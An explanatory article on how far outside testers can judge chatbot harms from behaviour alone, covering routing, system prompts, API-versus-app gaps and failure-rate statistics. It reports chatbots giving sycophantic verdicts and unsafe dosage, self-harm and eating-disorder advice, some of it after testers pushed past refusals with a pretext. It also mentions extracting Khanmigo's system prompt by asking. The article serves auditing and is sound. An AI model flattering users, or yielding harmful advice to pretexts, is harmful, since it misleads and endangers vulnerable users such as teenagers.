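# What outside testers can and cannot conclude about AI harms from behavior alone

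## What outside testers see and what they can claim

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Most current ones run on a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to continue a passage piece by piece. Some, like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are general assistants. Others do one job for a shop, a tax-software firm or a city government, and some of these give wrong answers. New York City's chatbot wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their employees' tips, and the TurboTax and H&R Block chatbots got simple questions about filing status wrong. Both cases appear in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025).

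Anyone can look for failures like these by typing questions and reading the answers. This is a black-box test, in which the tester sees only the system's inputs and outputs. Journalists, academics and campaign groups mostly work this way because companies rarely show them the model, its instructions or the records of its use. How much they can conclude depends on what happens between the question and the answer.

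### One prompt on its way through a chatbot

Suppose a pharmacy chain's website has a chatbot built on a model rented from an AI company. A customer logs in, writes that they took two paracetamol tablets an hour ago and still have a headache, and asks whether to take two more. The chatbot says yes, although the label requires a gap of at least four hours.

A customer's question reaches the chatbot along with information from their account, which can include a subscription level, saved preferences and a memory of earlier conversations. The company may also have placed the account in an experiment that compares two versions of the product. Testers know the settings on their own accounts and can turn some of them off. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both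 APIs and chatbot interfaces. They opened new accounts, turned off memory and chat history, and started every question in a clean browser. Their checks found no significant differences between accounts, but the researchers could not rule out undisclosed experiments.

Next, the operator's software adds its own text, called a system prompt, before the question. It might tell the pharmacy chatbot to be brief, to suggest the chain's own brands and to send emergencies to a doctor. The customer usually doesn't see it. Wang and colleagues tested publicly circulating copies of some companies' system prompts, but warned that the copies may be incomplete or out of date. Operators can also change the system prompt without changing the model. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for January 22, 2026, for example, announce a more conversational GPT-5.2 Instant under the heading "Personality System Prompt Update".

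Testers cannot always tell from the name on the screen which model receives their question. In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a router that moves sensitive or emotional messages to a different model mid-conversation. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025) that the switch happens message by message and that ChatGPT names the active model if the user asks. From March 2026, ChatGPT switched paying users who hit their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking to the smaller GPT-5.4 mini.

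Anthropic screens requests to its Fable models with classifiers, which its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes as smaller AI systems that detect risky requests or outputs. Many blocked requests go to one of the company's Opus models instead. When this happens in the chat apps, users see a notice and the name of the model that wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. A company can therefore make routing visible, but professional testers of Fable 5 could not readily tell whether the full model or a lesser one had answered under the Fable 5 name, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

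Before answering, the model may search the web, open a file or query the pharmacy's product database. The results are added to the prompt, but a tester may see only a link or two. Some products let the user turn search off. Gemini did not, so Wang and colleagues began each question with a request not to search. Retrieved text can also trigger the safety checks. Anthropic's classifiers check memory, files and search results along with the message, and the company warns that "a block can be triggered by content you didn't type".

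At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. In a chat product, the provider decides how much randomness to allow and how long the model reasons before answering, and the tester sees only one of the possible answers each time. The labels on the screen are only a rough guide to these settings. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the reasoning time of GPT-5.2 Thinking and by mistake also shortened it for the "Extended" setting, which it restored on February 4. Anyone who tested "Extended" between those dates got less reasoning time than the setting normally provides.

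Finally, a filter may check the model's output and block or replace it before the tester sees it. A tester cannot tell from a polite refusal alone whether it came from the model or the filter.

Wang and colleagues divide this pipeline more finely, into nine layers, and say no outsider can see two of them: the serving stack, which schedules and runs requests, and the exact weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

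Programmers can skip several of these stages by using an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send text to a model, usually with no memory and no system prompt except one they write. The API and the chat product are two access surfaces, or routes by which a tester reaches a system, and the same question can get different answers through each. An API often lets the tester choose a snapshot, which is a fixed version of a model, such as gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. The name gpt-5.3-chat-latest is instead an alias, which the provider can point to a new version. Many tests are also stateless, meaning that the model receives each prompt with no memory of earlier exchanges.

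### Who does the testing

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) sort auditors by their relationship to the organization being audited. Internal auditors are employees, external auditors are contractors, and third-party auditors are neither. Journalists and non-profits are third-party auditors unless the organization has hired them.

Outside testers use the audit study, a method that economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a well-known variant, researchers send employers equivalent résumés under different names, such as Emily and Lakisha, and compare the responses. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed using the method on internet platforms. They described five designs: reading the code, surveying users, sending automated queries,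 running sock puppets (invented accounts that pass for real users), and recruiting people to act as testers. They also noted that housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords, so no single landlord mattered much, while an audit of a search engine examines one company, which is likely to fight back.

Evaluators invited by a company work under different terms. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving them early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, for some evaluators, the model's written reasoning. In return, they sign non-disclosure agreements and submit their publications to OpenAI for approval. OpenAI offers them payment that doesn't depend on their findings.

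Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues object in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the company controls the terms whether it only grants access or also pays the testers. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and embed evaluators with "employee-like" privileges. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), such arrangements require deep access to infrastructure, staff and documents, but Kalkar and colleagues already report tensions over publishing the findings.

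Uninvited testers get none of this access, but they don't need a company's approval to publish. They risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) lists among the obstacles to outside scrutiny.

### Seven kinds of claim

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state which claim a test is meant to support. It names three types of claim: what a model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how models compare. Questions about harm to the public need more specific types, illustrated below with invented findings about the pharmacy chatbot.

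| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | It can do this | The chatbot advised a second dose after one hour. |
| Rate | How often | It does so in 4 of every 100 conversations about a second dose. |
| Comparison | More than another system | It does so more often than a rival chain's chatbot. |
| Change | More than before | It does so more often than it did in March. |
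| Cause | Why | It does so because its system prompt demands agreeable answers. |
| Absence | It does not do this | It never recommends an adult dose for a child. |
| Harm | People were hurt | Customers followed the advice and fell ill. |

### What one transcript can establish

Suppose a journalist has a genuine saved copy of the paracetamol conversation. It establishes the existence claim that the chatbot, in the form this account reached that day, gave this answer. That is enough to disprove any promise that the chatbot never gives such advice.

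Cen and Alur's notation makes it clear why one case can be enough here and nowhere else. They write a requirement as a function $g$ of the system $f$, which complies when $g(f) \le 0$. A cap on the worst answer looks like this:

$$g(f) = \max_{x \in S} \ell(f(x), x) - \eta$$

$S$ is the set of prompts that the requirement covers, $\ell$ scores the harm in an answer, and $\eta$ is the most harm allowed. A single answer that scores above $\eta$ lifts the maximum above it too, and the system has failed. A cap on unequal treatment of two groups of users, $G_1$ and $G_2$, has another shape:

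$$g(f) = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x) \mid G_2]\,\right| - \eta$$

Here $f(x)$ is a yes-or-no output, coded 1 or 0, and each $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many people. One answer fixes neither average.

A transcript also can't establish how often a behavior occurs, because it doesn't show the total number of conversations. It may also record an unusual response. When Wang and colleagues repeated questions in the chat products, in fresh windows and with memory off, two runs of the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time on average. For GPT-5.4 Thinking on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to, agreement fell to 77.5%. These were benchmark questions with fixed answers, so the figures don't carry over to medical advice, but they do show that a second try can come out differently. OpenAI accounts for this variation in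 its *Safety Bug Bounty*, which invites reports of safety flaws. OpenAI accepts cases of an attacker's text hijacking an AI agent only if the behavior recurs at least half the time.

Testers can compare one chatbot with another only if they give both the same prompts and score the responses the same way. To claim that a chatbot's behavior has changed, they also need an earlier measurement, and the journalist's transcript covers only one date.

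The cause of the bad answer is harder to establish, because any of the stages above could have produced it: a badly worded page that the search tool fetched, a saved preference for short replies, a smaller model used at a busy hour, or random variation in sampling. Wang and colleagues conclude that, even with thousands of answers, researchers who cannot intervene at specific layers cannot determine whether a shift in behavior came from a new model version, revised instructions, some other component or a mix. Routing also limits how the journalist should word the existence claim. The journalist can safely write "The pharmacy's chatbot said this," but "GPT-5.4 said this" may be false even if the page displays that name.

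A transcript of a good answer doesn't show that the system never gives bad ones. More transcripts help, but Cen and Alur point out that a test can reject the presumption that a system complies but cannot confirm it with statistical significance.

The journalist had no headache and took no tablets, so the test did not show that the advice harmed anyone. A real customer's saved conversation would show the advice they got, but someone would still have to find out what the customer did next.

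### The case for testing behavior anyway

Although prompting leaves many claims out of reach, Cen and Alur argue that auditors should not skip it and demand the company's files instead. An auditor could ask for the training data, the training procedure, the model's architecture (how its parts connect before training) or the trained model itself. The same data, procedure or architecture can each yield many different models, which may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, so only the trained model gives direct evidence of how the system behaves. Sending prompts, known as black-box access, is the weakest form of access to the trained model, and Cen and Alur therefore call it "minimally necessary" for an informative audit. They compare it to a crash test, which shows how a car holds up without anyone taking the engine apart.

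Reading an algorithm's code may also leave doubt about what it does. Sandvig and colleagues recall that after Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. Some resorted to feeding it data and watching the results.

Behavioral testing also has practical advantages. Testers choose their own inputs, so they can try situations that no customer has met yet. They can reuse the same test after the company rebuilds the model. Testing this way exposes no trade secrets, and nobody has to take the company's word for how its product behaves.

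Cen and Alur acknowledge that outside testers can't see everything, including what the developers intended and whether they followed good practice. In one of their examples, Facebook's ranking formula around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which amplified emotional posts. Outsiders could have noticed angrier feeds, but the problem became public only when a whistleblower disclosed it in 2021.

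They overstate one point, that black-box results "are guaranteed to be faithful" to behavior in practice. This holds only if the tester uses the same form of the system that customers use and the system responds to the tester as it would to anyone else. They list ensuring these conditions among the unsolved problems.

Harvey and colleagues' audit of Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot, shows what the method can do at its best. Just by sending Rufus messages, they found that it gave lower-quality answers to prompts in minoritized dialects of English, and that typos made the gap worse. They could make this comparison between groups of users without Amazon's help, but they could not have learned from the answers alone why the gap exists.

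## Choosing where to test: the API or the product people use

A tester who wants to know what the pharmacy chatbot tells customers can send questions to the chatbot on the chain's website, to the rented model behind it through an API, or to a home-made copy that combines that model with the chain's system prompt. Researchers have mostly used the API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites a review of 113 studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The review found that 96% of the studies relied mainly on APIs.

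### Cost, control and realism

A script can send thousands of prompts overnight through an API. The tester can pick a model snapshot, write the system prompt and set the temperature, which controls the randomness in each answer. But the API doesn't include the pharmacy's instructions, filters or product data, so the answers show how the rented model behaves under the tester's settings.

The tester should also access the model directly through its provider. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, began with OpenRouter, which passes requests to many companies' models. They dropped it when its scores differed by up to 10 points out of 100 from scores obtained through the providers' own APIs.

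The product gives the answers customers get, but collecting them is slow. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the APIs and websites of Gemini and ChatGPT in *Dual Standards*. They could not get a browser script to work on the websites, so they entered 100 statements into each chatbot by hand. Wang and colleagues automated the browser, but they limited themselves to 150 questions every three hours and cut six sets of test questions from 28,659 items to 858. One chatbot also turned long pasted prompts into file attachments, so their software had to enter the text another way. Klem and Peters collected 36,000 answers from chat products with a similar tool, so larger samples are possible. However, terms of service may forbid this kind of automation.

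### When a copy will do

A copy promises the API's speed with something closer to the product's behavior. Harvey and colleagues set out four questions for anyone considering one:

1. Can the tester afford to test the real chatbot? If so, a copy is probably unnecessary.
2. Does the tester know which model the chatbot runs on, and can a script query that model? If not, the copy may be too unlike the original for its results to mean anything.
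3. Does the tester know the system prompt? If not, the same problem arises.
4. Does the chatbot have other guardrails, such as filters, and can the tester reproduce them? If not, the copy may still be useful, but not for judging the behavior that those guardrails are meant to change.

A tester who uses a copy of the chatbot should also check it against the real one, at a minimum by entering some of the same prompts by hand and comparing the answers.

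Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutoring chatbot, was a good candidate to copy. Khan Academy had named the underlying model, and in October 2024 the researchers obtained a realistic-looking system prompt just by asking the chatbot for it. But Khanmigo uses a calculator for arithmetic, so a copy without one could make mistakes that pupils never see.

Harvey and colleagues copied Amazon's Rufus as a demonstration, although it was a poor candidate because Amazon keeps both the model and the system prompt private. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's, and sent it 1,620 prompts. They had entered 720 by hand in the real app. The copy had no access to Amazon's product pages, so they scored only whether each answer was "unsure", for example because it asked for clarification. On identical prompts, the copy's answer and the real Rufus's answer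 received the same score more than 90% of the time.

High agreement of this kind can be partly luck. If two unrelated chatbots were each unsure in 5 of every 100 answers, they would agree about 90% of the time by chance. The copy also had no product catalog to search, so testing it could not have revealed the clearest failure in the real Rufus. Speakers of African American English and Singaporean English often leave out the verb "to be", as in "This jacket machine washable?" For 25 of 36 product questions phrased this way, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. When the verb was included, it got only 6 of 108 questions wrong.

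### The same questions through both routes

Wang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two settings of Gemini. They took their questions from nine benchmarks, or standard test sets. Six covered general abilities such as school mathematics and common sense, and the other three covered social bias, sycophancy and expert knowledge. Between March and May 2026, the researchers ran every question five times through the API and five times through the product.

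Because a company can update its API or its app at any time, the software held each question until every session had selected its model and was ready to send, then submitted it everywhere within seconds. All accounts with each provider had the same subscription, and all requests came from the same network. The researchers stripped the formatting from the chat answers and graded them the same way as the API answers. One researcher checked 1,280 of the automatic gradings, mostly of answers marked wrong, and agreed with 98.7% of them.

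The paper says that every question got a new chat, but an appendix says that the social-bias questions shared a session. A rerun with separate chats gave almost the same scores for the two systems tested, so the discrepancy probably matters little.

To estimate the gap, they fitted this model:

$$p = (a + c_j + s_k + q_\ell) + (b + d_j)\,x$$

Here $p$ is the chance of a correct answer, and $x$ is 1 for the API and 0 for the chat product. The first bracket is the chat product's score, which depends on the benchmark ($c_j$), the system ($s_k$) and the question ($q_\ell$). The second is the gap between the API and the chat product, which averages $b$ and varies by benchmark ($d_j$). The average gap was 3.4 percentage points in the API's favor (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6). All seven systems scored higher through the API, by 1.9 to 4.6 points.

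The sycophancy test produced the largest gap between the API and the chat product. It uses posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each post is paired with a version told from the other side, and a system fails if it tells both parties they were not in the wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 27.4% of pairs through the API and 55.8% in the chat product, a gap of 28.4 points. The average gap across the other eight benchmarks is only about 2.4 points. In some results, the chat product did better than the API. On social bias, GPT 5.3 Instant scored 93.9% in ChatGPT and 91.5% through the API.

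The systems' rankings also carried over poorly from the API to the chat products. The correlation between the two orderings averaged 0.52, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is partly because some scores were close together. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, scores ranged only from about 92% to 96%, and the correlation was 0.11. On a test of expert knowledge, scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, and the correlation was 0.96. API results are therefore weak evidence that one company's chatbot is slightly better than another's, but a very large difference is more likely to hold in the chat products.

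### Why the cause remains unknown

The system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the gap. For five of the seven systems, Wang and colleagues added the publicly circulating system prompts to the API requests. The average gap, ignoring direction, barely changed, going from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Averaging the paper's separate results for each system and benchmark gives smaller gaps, 3.8 points without the prompts and 4.2 with them, but also shows no improvement.

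The added prompts did change the answers, sometimes by a lot. They just didn't reliably bring them closer to the product's:

| System and test | API | API with added prompt | Chat product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, expert knowledge | 63.1% | 55.5% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast, sycophancy | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, sycophancy | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |
| GPT 5.3 Instant, HellaSwag (common sense) | 88.3% | 63.0% | 91.3% |

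Higher scores are better on every measure. With the leaked prompt added to the API, Gemini scored close to its chat product on expert knowledge but above it on sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.3 Instant moved further from their chat products. Adding a leaked prompt can therefore make an API less like the product, and testers can detect this only by comparing the two.

The researchers also varied randomness, which made no significant difference to accuracy, and reasoning time, which mattered in one of eight comparisons. But they tested this on only two benchmarks, where the gap averaged 2.4 points, and neither had one of the largest gaps. On WinoGrande, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% in ChatGPT. With reasoning switched off, GPT 5.4 scored 85.4% through the API. The experiments therefore don't rule out that less reasoning in ChatGPT explains part of the WinoGrande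 gap.

The two routes may not even have led to the same model. Outsiders can't check this, so Wang and colleagues matched each model name shown on screen to the closest API name. For GPT 5.3 Instant, that name was an alias. If a provider ran a different version in its app, or routed some messages elsewhere, the study compared different models rather than two routes to the same one. The researchers call this a central limitation. People using the chat products did get different results from programs using the APIs, but nobody outside the companies can say whether the products' extra layers caused the difference.

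### No fixed correction

Other comparisons suggest that the gap between the API and the chat product isn't stable, so testers probably can't use the API and adjust the result. Klem and Peters used the same Reddit material with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and scored several kinds of sycophancy, including softened criticism. Overall, the first three were more sycophantic in the chat product. ChatGPT's rate was 81.6% there and 63.6% through the API. DeepSeek was less sycophantic in its chat product, where it cleared both parties in 43.0% of the paired quarrels, compared with 82.3% through the API. Klem and Peters repeated the chat tests and got largely the same results, but they could not identify the cause of the differences.

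The two studies also disagree about ChatGPT. On the paired quarrels, Klem and Peters found that version 5.3 failed 24.2 points more often in the chat product than through the API. Wang and colleagues found that it failed 3 points less often in the product, a difference that could be due to chance. The teams used different samples of posts and different accounts, and neither study shows why their results differ. Testers therefore can't safely rely on a gap between the API and the product reported in an earlier paper, even for the same model and test.

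The most extreme case comes from Scarso and colleagues, who asked models to rate the scientific credibility of an ethnonationalist claim from 0 to 100. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged about 75 through the API and 72 on the web. By February 2026, the API average was still 75, but the web average had fallen to 5.5. Thirteen of the fifteen web answers were a bare 0 and the other two were 40 and 42, which the researchers interpreted as a breakdown, so the low average may not reflect a better judgment of the claim. Whether a model behaves worse through the API or in the product can also differ between generations of one company's models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), GPT-4o behaved worse through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 behaved worse in ChatGPT, by a smaller margin.

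Chat products may be more cautious than their APIs on sensitive subjects, even where they are more sycophantic. Lipphardt and colleagues sent 100 statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and crime to Gemini and ChatGPT through both the web and the API. They then asked graders which of the two answers was more moderated, for instance by warnings or evasions. GPT-4o, one of the graders, judged the web answer more moderated in 18 cases for each chatbot, and the API answer more moderated in 9 cases for Gemini and 13 for ChatGPT.

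The ChatGPT difference of 18 to 13 could easily be chance, and the size of the effect depends strongly on the grader. The split was 78 to 5 with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the grader, but 3 to 1 with human graders, who saw no difference in the rest. A separate classifier, which judged each answer on its own, reversed the result for Gemini, marking a higher share of API answers (89%) than web answers (78%) as moderated. The study gives some reason to expect websites to be stricter than APIs, but no usable estimate of how much stricter.

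A comparison between the API and the chat product also fails if anything else changes. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, gave models psychological questionnaires in Russian. Seven models scored lower on hostility through the API than in their chat products. But the chat answers came from 15 volunteers, who used their own accounts with models they had used for months. The API prompt also asked for the first answer that came to mind, while the chat prompt asked for an accurate one. The volunteers' histories with the models or the prompt wording could explain the difference in scores just as well as the switch from API to chat product.

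### When "that was not our product" is a fair reply

Suppose a journalist tests the model behind the pharmacy chatbot through its API, gets dangerous dosage advice in 10 of 100 answers, and reports that the pharmacy's chatbot gives such advice. The chain can fairly object that the journalist did not test its product. The journalist tested the model without the chain's instructions, filters and data, and cannot calculate the chatbot's failure rate from the model's. The test does not even show that customers can get the same bad answers on the website.

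The company that sells access to the model through an API can't use the same defense against a claim about that model. Other businesses build on the API, perhaps with no added safeguards, and the test shows them what they are buying. The defense also fails if the journalist tested the website. A company that rejects outsiders' API results as evidence about its app should not offer its own API scores as evidence that the app is safe.

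Even when a company fairly objects that a journalist tested the API instead of its product, the product's failure rate is still unknown and could be higher than the API's. Most of the chat products in these studies did worse on sycophancy. The company can run the journalist's prompts on its product and publish the answers, so the journalist should ask it to.

### A procedure

1. **Test on the surface the claim is about.** For a claim about customers, use the product they use and record the account type, settings and date. For a claim about what developers are buying, use the provider's own API and name the snapshot.
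2. **Run a smaller matched sample on the other surface.** Draw prompts at random from the main test and send them in the same words, within the same hours, each in a new chat. Repeat them equally often on both sides, and hide from the grader which surface produced each answer. With 100 prompts on each surface and failures in about 30% of answers, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 13 percentage points. That is enough to detect Haiku's 28-point gap on sycophancy but not the 3.4-point average.
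3. **Report both results separately, without averaging them or guessing at the cause.** The journalist might write: "The pharmacy's website gave unsafe advice in 12 of 200 answers. We sent 100 of the same prompts to the underlying model through its API and got unsafe advice in 9. We don't know whether the website runs the same version."

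## Choosing prompts and counting failures

Suppose the journalist reports that the pharmacy's chatbot gave unsafe advice in 12 of 200 answers, or 6%. That figure can mislead in three ways. The journalist may have picked unusually hard or easy questions. The chatbot may have given more bad answers than usual by chance. And the grader, the person or model that decides which answers count as unsafe, may have made mistakes. Repeating the same questions reduces only the error due to chance.

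Many testers report no margin of error. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

### What a failure rate describes

A failure rate is an average over the prompts in the test:

$$R = \sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the chance that prompt $i$ gets a harmful answer, and $w_i$ is that prompt's share of the test. The chatbot determines each $p_i$, but the tester chooses the shares.

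Suppose the pharmacy chatbot gives unsafe advice to 40% of customers who push for an early second dose and to 1% of customers who ask ordinary questions about medicines. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would find a failure rate of 20.5%. If only 1 customer in 100 pushes for an early dose, the rate among customers is about 1.4%, but the journalist can't calculate that without knowing how often customers ask each kind of question. A test's failure rate describes users only if the tester drew the prompts at random from real use, which usually requires records that only the company holds.

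Companies also test with hard prompts, because ordinary ones turn up too few failures to learn from. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had selected conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The other 9% is therefore not an estimate of the share of suicidal users who get a bad answer. Likewise, an outside group's failure rate on hard prompts doesn't show how often the model fails in ordinary use.

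### The "Fake Friend" test

On August 6, 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published *Fake Friend*, one of the best-known outside tests of ChatGPT. The group's researchers wrote 60 prompts, 20 each about self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and substance abuse. They first tried the prompts in ChatGPT, using three accounts registered to invented 13-year-olds. Then they sent each prompt to OpenAI's API 20 times and labeled the 1,200 answers by hand.

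| Theme | Harmful answers | Share of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 176 | 44% |
| Eating disorders | 264 | 66% |
| Substance abuse | 198 | 50% |
| All | 638 of 1,200 | 53% |

One prompt asks whether steroids make you bigger and taller, a question a curious teenager might type. Others ask for diets of a few hundred calories a day or for ways to hide an eating disorder from family. Each prompt counts for one-sixtieth of the result, however often teenagers ask it. The 53% therefore describes ChatGPT's model on these 60 prompts, and a different list could have given a much higher or lower figure.

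The API results don't describe how ChatGPT treats 13-year-olds, because the requests did not come from the teenagers' accounts. The evidence about those accounts comes from the conversations in the app, where 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. Through the API, only 36 did, even though each prompt was tried 20 times. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because in the app the researchers could push back when ChatGPT refused, for instance by saying that a request was "for a presentation".

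OpenAI did not dispute the count or directly address the findings, according to the Associated Press report *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). The company said that its work on sensitive situations was ongoing and that conversations can start out harmless and shift into more sensitive territory.

### Why 1,200 answers are worth about 80

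The usual 95% margin of error for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ answers is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a tester repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the results should differ from the true rate by no more than the margin of error. For a result of 53% from 1,200 answers, that margin is 2.8 percentage points.

But the formula assumes that the answers are independent, and 20 answers to one prompt are not. If a prompt gets a harmful answer once, it will probably get one again. Statisticians measure this with the within-prompt correlation, $\rho$. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than answers to different prompts, and 1 if each prompt always gets the same result. With $m$ answers per prompt, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

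$$D = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, then $D = 1 + 19 \times 0.5 = 10.5$. Dividing 1,200 by 10.5 leaves about 114 effective answers, and the margin becomes about 9 points.

The figures in "Fake Friend" imply an even higher correlation between answers to the same prompt. Only 36 of the 60 prompts produced any harmful answers through the API, so the other 24 produced 20 harmless answers each. All 638 harmful answers came from those 36 prompts, which failed 89% of the time. Even if the 36 were equally likely to fail, the correlation would be about 0.75, and any differences between them would raise it. A correlation of 0.75 leaves about 79 effective answers and a margin of error of 11 points. At the maximum correlation of 1, there would be 60 effective answers, one per prompt, and a margin of 13 points.

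If the 60 prompts are treated as a sample from a larger set of similar questions, the margin of error is 11 to 13 points, and the failure rate across that set could be well under half. That margin understates the uncertainty, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves rather than drawing them at random.

For a claim about exactly these 60 prompts, the only source of error is variation between repeated answers, which gives a margin of at most about 1.4 points. The simple formula's 2.8 points is too wide for that claim and much too narrow for one about dangerous questions in general. The center calls the harmful outputs "reproducible", and the 89% failure rate on 36 prompts supports that well, but the data don't support a precise estimate for dangerous questions in general.

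Testers can get a much smaller margin from the same number of answers by writing more prompts and repeating each one less. With a correlation of 0.5 and a failure rate of 53%, 1,200 answers give these margins:

| Prompts | Answers per prompt | Effective answers | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 114 | 9.2 |
| 240 | 5 | 400 | 4.9 |
| 600 | 2 | 800 | 3.5 |
| 1,200 | 1 | 1,200 | 2.8 |

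With only 60 prompts and this correlation, no number of repeats can provide as much information as more than 120 independent answers. Repeats are still useful for showing that a model reliably fails on a particular prompt, or that it complies on the fifth try after refusing the first four.

The center later compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and, according to Futurism, counted 63 harmful answers out of 120 for GPT-5 and 52 out of 120 for GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the test used the API, without the chat product's extra safeguards, and did not reflect improvements the company had made in early October. Chance could also explain the difference of 9 percentage points, since its margin of error is about 13 points if the two sets of answers are independent.

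If both models got the same prompts, the tester can compare them better by looking only at the prompts where one failed and the other didn't. Suppose GPT-5 alone failed on 13 prompts and GPT-4o alone on 2. That would be strong evidence that GPT-5 did worse on this kind of prompt. A split of 31 to 20 would give the same totals of 63 and 52, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Testers who compare systems should therefore publish the result for each prompt along with the totals.

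### Intervals for small samples

The margin formula is also unreliable when there are few answers or few failures, even if every answer comes from a different prompt. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve, and the curve fits badly in these cases.

If the pharmacy chatbot fails once in 30 prompts, the formula gives a failure rate of 3.3% plus or minus 6.4 points, or −3.1% to 9.8%. A failure rate can't be negative, and the top of the interval is too low. The formula uses the observed rate to estimate how much results vary, so a sample that happens to contain few failures looks more precise than it is. With no failures, the margin shrinks to zero.

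Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and checked how often each kind of interval contained the known true rate. With 100 questions, the formula's 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which testers get by resampling their own data thousands of times, were also too narrow.

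Two alternatives worked well. The Wilson interval contains every true rate $\theta$ that would make the observed rate $\hat p$ unsurprising:

$$|\hat p - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

The square root now contains the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so the interval stays between 0 and 1 and doesn't shrink to a single point when there are no failures. For 1 failure in 30, it runs from 0.6% to 16.7%. The other alternative is a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After $k$ failures in $n$ answers, the updated distribution is $\text{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k)$. For 1 failure in 30, its middle 95% runs from 0.8% to 16.7%. Either interval is a good choice, and standard software computes both.

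Arawjo tested more methods in simulations for evalstats, a free Python package that picks an interval to suit the data. He also recommends the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items. The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

The two papers differ on how to compare two systems on the same prompts. Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian method. Arawjo found that this method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, and that an older and faster formula, the Bonett–Price interval, was more reliable in the worst cases. Testers can use Bonett–Price unless they have a reason to prefer the Bayesian method.

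Neither Wilson nor the simple Bayesian interval allows for repeated prompts. Feeding all 1,200 "Fake Friend" answers into either would give almost the same misleading 3-point margin as before. Bowyer and colleagues tried the standard repair, a standard error that allows for clusters of related questions, and found it too narrow in small tests. What worked was a model that gives each cluster its own failure rate:

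$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\big(d\theta,\ d(1-\theta)\big)$$

Here each prompt and its repeats form one cluster, $\theta_t$ is the failure rate of prompt $t$, $\theta$ is the overall rate, and $d$ controls how alike the prompts are. The within-prompt correlation in this model is $1/(d+1)$, so $d = 1$ gives the 0.5 used above. The software estimates $d$ from the data. Evalstats has its own intervals for repeated runs, but Arawjo has not yet validated them. A tester can avoid these complications by sending each prompt once and using the Wilson interval.

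### When the grader is wrong

A tester with thousands of answers will often have a language model grade them. Two numbers describe such a grader. Its sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that it marks as harmful, and its specificity is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmless. The observed rate mixes real failures with false alarms:

$$\text{observed} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true} + (1-\text{specificity})(1-\text{true})$$

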